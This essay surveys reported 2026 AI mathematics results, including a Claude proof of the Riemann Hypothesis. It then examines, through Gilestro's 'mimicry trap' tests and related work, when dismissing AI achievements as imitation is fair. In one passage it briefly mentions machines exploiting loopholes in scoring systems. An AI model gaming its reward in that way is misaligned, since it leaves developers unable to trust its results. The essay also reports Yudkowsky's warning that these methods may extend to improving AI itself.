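The proof followed a run of AI results in mathematics. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Lean's list of milestones for that month includes Google DeepMind's announcement of proofs of nine other Erdős problems. In July Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

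Claude first attempted the Riemann Hypothesis in August and failed, but it improved a related result, the share of the zeta function's zeros that mathematicians can prove to be where Riemann predicted. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this share rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians examined the work and that a Lean version passed Comparator.

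Brian Conrey had already proved in 1989 that the share was above 40%. At the pace of the following three decades, a gain of more than 25 points would have taken several centuries. By the standard AI Impacts used for technology, this was a large discontinuity. But the share gave little indication of when a full proof would come, since even 99.9% would leave room for infinitely many exceptions. Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the problem was "no closer to being solved". That was a fair description of the mathematics in August, but it was wrong as a forecast, because a proof followed within three months.

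In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". He also accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied. The verification was less straightforward than for the Riemann proof. According to Torres, the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If so, the Lean theorem could still be correct, but the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is.

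OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's figure of 377, while the figure in Understanding AI is 706 significant results. In his post of 12 November, Buzzard noted that many of them had yet to undergo the last two of his tests. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore drew on a rival company's published work, much as Hanson would expect.

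On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, without the outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described that argument as readable but incomplete. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since announced a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Mathematicians consider that question related to P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's problems.

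### How few people expected it

Even after these results, hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | Some time in the 2040s |
| Tao | 35 days before the announcement | Needs "something beyond current AI", "maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus | Just before the announcement | 2035 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | Earlier in 2026 | 10% chance of a solution to any further Clay problem by the end of the year |

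The Metaculus figures come from thezvi, who warns that many of the site's users rarely update their forecasts. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

Others had doubted that machines could do such work at all. The mathematician Keith Devlin had suggested the Riemann Hypothesis as a possible example of a problem that people can solve and AI cannot, though he allowed that such a claim would be hard to prove. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That may still be true of much of mathematicians' work, such as explaining an argument to colleagues, but it is no longer true of finding proofs.

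Afterwards, prediction markets implied a better than even chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. thezvi considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

### Can a checked proof be a simulation?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the result "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", mocking the best-known description of language models as imitators. His expectations had changed quickly. In September 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that AI could help a mathematician who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper.

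The title is unfair to one of the two claims behind the phrase, which is that language models work without any reference to meaning. Bender and her co-authors made that claim, and a Lean proof cannot refute it. Lean's kernel compares symbols by fixed rules, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. If one program can check a proof without understanding it, perhaps another can find a proof without understanding it.

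The other claim, that models only stitch together pieces of their training text, is much harder to maintain. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so it certainly reuses old ideas, as human proofs do. But no training text contained a valid way to combine those ideas to prove the hypothesis.

If every step of a proof is valid, it is a proof whoever or whatever produced it, and mathematicians can use the result. In this way a proof is like a sum and unlike a rainstorm, which a computer can simulate without producing any rain. Thousands of published papers assume the hypothesis, and any conclusion that depends only on the part now proved has become a theorem. These results hold even if, as Searle's position implies, Claude only simulated the thinking that led to the proof.

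A few people did say the proof itself was not real. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a self-described physics student who claimed on the first day to have found a potentially fatal flaw. After the certification, she repeated that the code "does not prove Riemann", and accounts with large followings shared her claims. She was alleging an error rather than simulation, so evidence could settle the matter. She would be right only if Mathlib misstates the hypothesis or all the checkers accepted a false step.

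The prominent critics of language models had mostly been arguing about other things. In June 2025, Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the models are great on familiar problems but that "On anything else they are suspect." The Riemann proof is a serious counterexample, since Claude had no existing solution to copy. But a model whose work Lean checks is also the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), he also called OpenAI's earlier Erdős result "Clearly impressive". LeCun's reply to Musk about driving denied only that superintelligence had arrived, which is compatible with accepting the proof.

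Mathematicians' main complaint was that people do not understand the argument. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Tao ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Searle asked whether the machine understood its answers, but these mathematicians were asking whether people understood the proof, so Rubinstein's explanation or Alpöge's promised paper could satisfy them.

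### Whether the ability extends beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky regards the proof as a warning. He wrote that the Riemann Hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. There is some evidence for this, since he himself asked readers in December 2024 to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. He fears that the same methods will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 15%.

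Understanding AI takes the warning seriously but suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Deep Blue's skill was also limited to chess, but Claude already writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

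Much depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Both offer clear tests, of whether a proof is valid or whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. But Lean can reject a faulty step quickly and with little computing power, whereas a full test of a training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one.

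## How to judge a claim that an achievement is only simulation

Few achievements can be checked as reliably as Lean checks a proof. When a machine passes a law exam or diagnoses an illness, critics can accept the result and still say that it only imitated the ability. Some of these complaints are worth investigating because evidence could show them to be wrong, while others would survive any evidence. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) offers tests for telling the two kinds apart. Gilestro is a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insect cognition, where sceptics have often made similar complaints.

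### A belief that no evidence can change

Gilestro describes the mimicry trap as a combination of three things. Someone already believes that a certain kind of entity cannot have an ability. The entity then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The believer redescribes this evidence, for example as imitation or memorisation, in a way that protects the belief. Each step can be reasonable alone. People have good reason to doubt that a parrot reciting a sonnet understands it, and the parrot is probably repeating what it heard. The combination becomes a trap only when no possible evidence could change the belief.

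Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who wrote accomplished poetry in Boston. In 1772 printers refused to publish it because they did not believe an African woman had written it, and eighteen prominent Bostonians had to sign a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", without identifying any fault that a better poem could have corrected. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, since nothing in the debate about AI resembles the wrong done to enslaved people.

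In another example, some bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. When the demonstrator had gone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen only a more distant one move. A bee that merely copied would have rolled the same ball as the demonstrator, so the claim of "mere imitation" was testable, and it was false. Critics who then call the behaviour a reflex need to say what the bees would do differently if it were one.

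### The seven tests

Gilestro turns this diagnosis into seven tests:

| Test | Kind | Question for the critic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Structural | What evidence would change your mind? | No result could ever count |
| Invisible absence | Structural | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The outputs match, but the machine supposedly lacks an essence |
| Ontological precedence | Structural | Does the conclusion follow from what the entity is? | The verdict is the same whatever the entity does |
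| Consistency | Symptomatic | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a stricter standard |
| Goal-post | Symptomatic | Did the criterion change after a machine met it? | An accepted test loses its value once a machine passes |
| Mechanism | Symptomatic | Do you object to how the machine works or to what it does? | The method alone cancels the performance |
| Contamination | Symptomatic | Does learning disqualify the machine? | Training counts against a machine, but schooling does not count against a person |

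Gilestro argues that failing one structural test is enough to identify the trap, because these tests describe the trap itself. Failing a symptomatic test identifies it only when a critic uses the same kind of objection against everything, since any single objection may be sound. He also says that ontological precedence is the general structural test and the other two are special cases of it. A critic who fails all three has therefore made only one mistake.

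Gilestro considers the philosopher Luciano Floridi the clearest case. Floridi calls AI "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires handling meanings, and language models handle only the form of text, so they are not intelligent. The conclusion follows, but no output could count against it, because Floridi could attribute any output to more skilful handling of form. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender named a finding that would show a model handling meaning.

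Gilestro is less convincing on a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, which had six language models and a group of non-experts judge the credibility of news sources. By his account, the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time and the people did no better than chance, yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. He argues well that this is a double standard. But he also classes the study as unfalsifiable, although its claim that the models rely on associations between words could be tested by rewriting a reliable outlet's articles in a sensational style and seeing whether the models' ratings fall.

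### The concession test

Gilestro condenses the structural tests into a single challenge. Suppose that language models keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match or beat human experts on unfamiliar problems and researchers find ever more sophisticated representations inside them. At what point would the critic concede that this is no longer mimicry? He sets three conditions for an answer:

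- It must name a test that someone could run, with a measurable outcome. "Genuine understanding" does not qualify.
- The same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the critic must not deliberately set the bar above human performance.
- The critic must name the test before the evidence arrives and agree to change the verdict if the machine passes.

For example, a critic might agree in advance to accept that a model can follow stories if it passes a test on 200 newly written ones. The model would pass if scrambling the order of events lowered its score no more than it lowered the scores of adult readers. The ten tasks in Marcus's bet come close to meeting the conditions, except for the three that require prize-winning work.

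People sometimes concede that they were wrong to dismiss an achievement. Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom AlphaGo defeated, said after the match that he had thought the program was "merely a machine", according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). His use of the past tense suggests he had changed his mind.

The third condition has a weakness, as chess shows. If Hofstadter had attached such a promise to his forecast about chess, he would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent in 1997, which would have been a mistake. When a machine passes a test, either it has the ability or the test did not require it. A critic should therefore commit to a varied set of tests, because a machine is unlikely to pass all of them by methods as narrow as Deep Blue's.

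### Doubts that Gilestro accepts

Gilestro does not think that all scepticism about language models falls into the trap. He lists seven serious grounds for it and treats them differently:

| Ground for doubt | Gilestro's view |
|---|---|
| Meaning depends on having a body | Legitimate, but not about intelligence as he defines it |
| Understanding language means taking part in social practices, such as making promises and answering for them | The same |
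| A model's symbols have no causal link to perception and action | An open question that evidence can help to answer |
| A model conforms to rules of correct speech without recognising them as rules | The same |
| Training on human text may produce a simulator of conversation and not a participant | The same |
| A model has no goals of its own | Fair about particular systems, but a trap if no system could ever answer it |
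| Benchmarks reward fluency and skill at taking tests | Fair about particular tests, but a trap if no measurement could ever answer it |

He also leaves out consciousness and moral status, so someone can accept everything he says about intelligence and still doubt that a machine feels anything. He does not object to people remaining undecided, provided they say which question they are undecided about and what would help settle it.

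His strongest claims are about complete systems, with tools and memory, and he claims very little for a bare network trained only to predict text. Some disagreements disappear once people specify which of the two they mean. A critic who says a language model has no lasting memory and an engineer who says an AI agent keeps notes for weeks can both be right.

Gilestro concludes that people who flatly deny that language models are intelligent must now offer evidence for their view instead of treating it as the default. He admits this is his most contested claim, but readers can use his tests without accepting it.

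### Does the framework assume functionalism?

Philosophers who reject functionalism can object that Gilestro's definition of intelligence assumes his conclusion. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible behaviour. By that definition, any machine with this capacity is intelligent, and Searle's position automatically fails the falsifiability test. Gilestro replies that he is not claiming functionalism is the correct theory of mind. He asks only that critics say what further property they require, why it belongs to intelligence rather than to something else, such as consciousness, and what evidence would bear on it.

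The request for evidence is too strict a test for some philosophical arguments. People have to judge Searle's argument, for example, by examining its premises, and no experiment could refute Gilestro's definition of intelligence. So failing the test does not show that Searle's view is false.

Gilestro also appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that a theory should not assume more things than it needs. Suppose that "real" understanding is a hidden property E that makes no difference to anything a machine does or to anything researchers find inside it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the machine has E after seeing some evidence are

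odds before × P(evidence if it has E) / P(evidence if it lacks E).

Because the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Gilestro concludes that E only protects an opinion the sceptic already held. This is a good argument against citing a machine's performance as evidence that it lacks E. But the equation applies equally to believers, so someone 90% sure that the machine had E would stay 90% sure. Many people also think they know from their own experience what it is to understand a sentence, so they will not accept that E is an unnecessary assumption.

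Some opponents of functionalism make demands much like Gilestro's. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) argues that functionalism confuses "imitation with being", but also that any account of intelligence must offer falsifiable criteria. It proposes testing how a system acts when rules conflict and whether it can apply its reasons to unfamiliar subjects.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise in which people may provisionally say that a language model knows or believes something, because saying so assumes little about its inner nature. They advise more caution about saying that it is conscious. On this view, a critic who denies that a chatbot feels anything and a defender who says it knows things may both be right.

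### When changing the criterion is honest

The goal-post test faults anyone who changes a criterion after a machine meets it, but sometimes a machine's success shows that the criterion was wrong. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares this to a false summit, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees higher ground beyond. Its example comes from a class on friendship with chatbots. A student realised that they had always expected to meet their close online friends if one of them travelled nearby. Nobody had listed this expectation as part of friendship until chatbots offered everything else.

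The essay borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate honest revision from excuses. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which accounted for past observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. An observer pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Both groups protected a theory from awkward evidence, but only the second made a new prediction that could have failed.

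By this standard, ARC Prize was justified in replacing its tests as models mastered them, because each new version was a testable prediction about which tasks would still be hard for machines. Those predictions proved partly wrong. When the essay appeared, the two leading models it cites scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but by September 2026 Astra had reached 62.7% under the standard conditions.

The foundation also kept its goal fixed while it changed the tests. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes repeatedly designing tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until the gap between the two disappears. By that criterion, AGI had not arrived in January 2026. The criterion's weakness is that it sets no limit on how long designers must search for such tasks. If a thousand attempts produce one unimportant puzzle that defeats a model, someone could still say that the gap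 exists.

The philosopher Buckner (2021) describes the dishonest kind of revision in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warning that words such as "genuine" and "real" are often mere honours that critics can redefine whenever a machine qualifies. Some critics argued that neural networks do not really learn because they cannot formally demonstrate what they have learned. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children do not really learn to walk.

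Someone who revises a test fairly should admit that the old forecast failed, explain what the old test missed, and propose a new test that the machine might pass. It also matters whether the same person held both positions. Gilestro notes that many philosophers had rejected the Turing test as sufficient long before machines passed it. They did not move the goalposts by ignoring the result, but people who had relied on the test did move them if they called it a test of deception once machines had passed.

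### Leaked questions and unequal comparisons

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Some of the doubt was well founded. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that BERT relied on giveaway words in a test of arguments. They also warn that models with hundreds of billions of parameters might find correlations in any test that are too subtle for people to notice. This is a good reason to design better tests, but using it to dismiss every score would fail Gilestro's contamination test, because nobody could ever prove that no such correlation exists.

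Leaked questions are a simpler fault, and arithmetic can limit how much they explain. Suppose that a share c of the test questions leaked into the training data, that the model answers all of those correctly, and that its accuracy on the rest is a. Its score is then c + (1 − c)a. For a model that scores 90%:

| Share of questions leaked | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 87.5% |
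| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |

A critic who thinks the model's real accuracy is 50% must believe that four-fifths of the questions leaked into its training data. Researchers can check this by searching that data or testing the model on new questions. Gilestro praises a team that ran a Google model on 700 of Erdős's open problems and obtained five apparently new solutions. The team searched the model's working for signs that it had copied an existing proof.

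Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. But a failure may also have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. Early language models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they received the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.

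Buckner uses the term anthropofabulation for the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. One of his examples is the complaint that machines need far more data than people. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner therefore thinks it fair to count the session as tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

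Replaying experiences mentally reduces the difference in data between people and AI systems, but doesn't always remove it. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. To match AlphaGo, Lee would have had to replay each game in his head 2,000 times.

Buckner's other examples are stronger. Critics mocked neural networks for giving confident labels to meaningless images, but the networks had to choose from a list and could not answer "none of these". People given the same list could predict the networks' choices with high accuracy. Critics also complain that machines exploit loopholes in a scoring system instead of doing what its designers intended. Buckner replies that some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues to earn points, and nobody concluded from this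 that they could not understand the game.

### Demands on people who announce a threshold

People who announce that a machine has crossed a threshold should face equal demands, and should first say what kind of threshold they mean. If they mean that the machine differs in kind from earlier ones, they need evidence of a new ability or a new way of working. If they mean that its consequences will be much larger, they need evidence from outside the laboratory.

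They should also fix the definition beforehand. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much depends on it by examining the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the preprint compares the verdicts of different families of definition:

| What the definition measures | Is the claim justified? |
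|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile across the abilities that psychologists test in people | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Ability to replace human labour | Unclear without evidence about jobs |

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that other people need to repeat it. The exercise still shows why someone who chooses a definition after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want. In the preprint, Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a machine has met it, and who may change it. Profiting from a definition doesn't make a company's definition wrong, but someone outside the company should judge whether a machine meets it.

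Results can be compared fairly only if they were measured in the same way, as the dispute over Astra's harness showed. Selective reporting causes a similar problem. A company that runs twenty tests and announces its best three will seem ahead of an equally good rival that reports all twenty.

Claims also need independent checking. OpenAI's Olympiad score was probably right, but people had to trust markers the company had chosen. The Riemann proof required much less trust because outsiders could run the checks themselves.

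Lastly, people who announce a threshold should look for effects outside the test. If a company claims that its system can do an accountant's work, it could say in advance what share of a month's real accounts the system must complete without correction, and the lower share at which the company would withdraw the claim. This applies the concession test to enthusiasts, and neither Brockman nor Huang said what would make him withdraw his claim when he announced AGI. A mathematical threshold needs a different test because a proof is valid even if no business uses it. Economic effects matter there only to someone who claims that the ability will spread.

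### The cases compared

The table compares seven disputes with the 1997 chess match. In the disputes about takeoff, emergent abilities and AI 2027, critics mostly doubted a jump in ability or a forecast, rather than whether AI understands.

| Case | What critics conceded | What they denied | Did they name a falsifier? | What happened next | Was the dismissal right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | It beat the champion | That it understood chess or had general intelligence | Hofstadter had, in effect, years earlier | Later networks learned dozens of games without a change of algorithm | Capability: no. Generality: yes. Understanding: largely yes |
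| Searle's Chinese room, 1980 | Perfect answers | Understanding | No, and no behaviour could count | Machines learned to converse fluently | Capability and generality: no claim. Understanding: unsettled |
| Parrots and the octopus, 2020–21 | Fluent text | Meaning, and any model of the world | Yes, questions such as the one about the bear | Chatbots answered them, and a network tracked an Othello board | Capability: mostly no. Generality: partly. Understanding: unsettled |
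| Sudden takeoff, from 2008 | Machines will surpass people | That one project will leap far ahead | Partly, through the Olympiad bet and a test of world output | AI won gold early, but rival companies stayed close | Capability: too cautious about speed, right so far about rivals |
| Emergent abilities, from 2023 | Larger models score higher | That the jumps are real | Yes, jumps should vanish under smoother scoring | Many vanished, but some changes during training stayed abrupt | Capability: right about many jumps, not all |
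| AI 2027, 2025 | AI is improving | That the forecast deserves trust | titotal did; people who say "only a model" do not | Its authors corrected errors and moved their dates later | Capability: right about the errors, too early to judge the forecast |
| Claims of AGI, 2026 | High scores | General intelligence | Marcus and ARC Prize did; Feser did not | Astra learned unfamiliar games but did poorly at automating work | Capability: partly. Generality: yes, by stricter definitions. Understanding: unsettled |
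| Riemann proof, 2026 | Nearly everyone accepted the proof | Earlier, that AI could find one; now, that it shows wider ability | Devlin had tentatively named this very problem | Independent programs confirmed the proof | Capability: no. Generality: open. Understanding: unsettled |

Critics did worst when they predicted what machines would be unable to do. Their forecasts about chess, the bear and the Riemann Hypothesis all failed, but to their credit, they had been specific enough for everyone to see it. Searle's argument has never failed in this way, but only because it never ruled out any performance.

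Critics have been right most often about generality, since both Deep Blue and Astra were much better at some things than at others. But this objection is narrower than it used to be. Deep Blue would have needed complete reprogramming to play another game. Astra can do a very wide range of work, so its critics have to point to particular kinds of work that it does less well.

Chess is also unusual because critics could show what the program lacked. Engineers knew exactly how Deep Blue chose its moves, and the program could not answer simple questions about the game. Large language models can discuss their answers at length, but nobody fully knows how they reach them. The claim that they are "only statistics" is therefore a guess about their inner workings, and experiments like the one with Othello can test it.

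The disputes over emergent abilities and Apple's puzzles went better than most, because the critics made claims specific enough for other researchers to check.

These cases probably make sceptics look worse than they are. People remember a critic who called something impossible shortly before a machine did it, but rarely one who correctly called a program shallow, because the program has been forgotten too.
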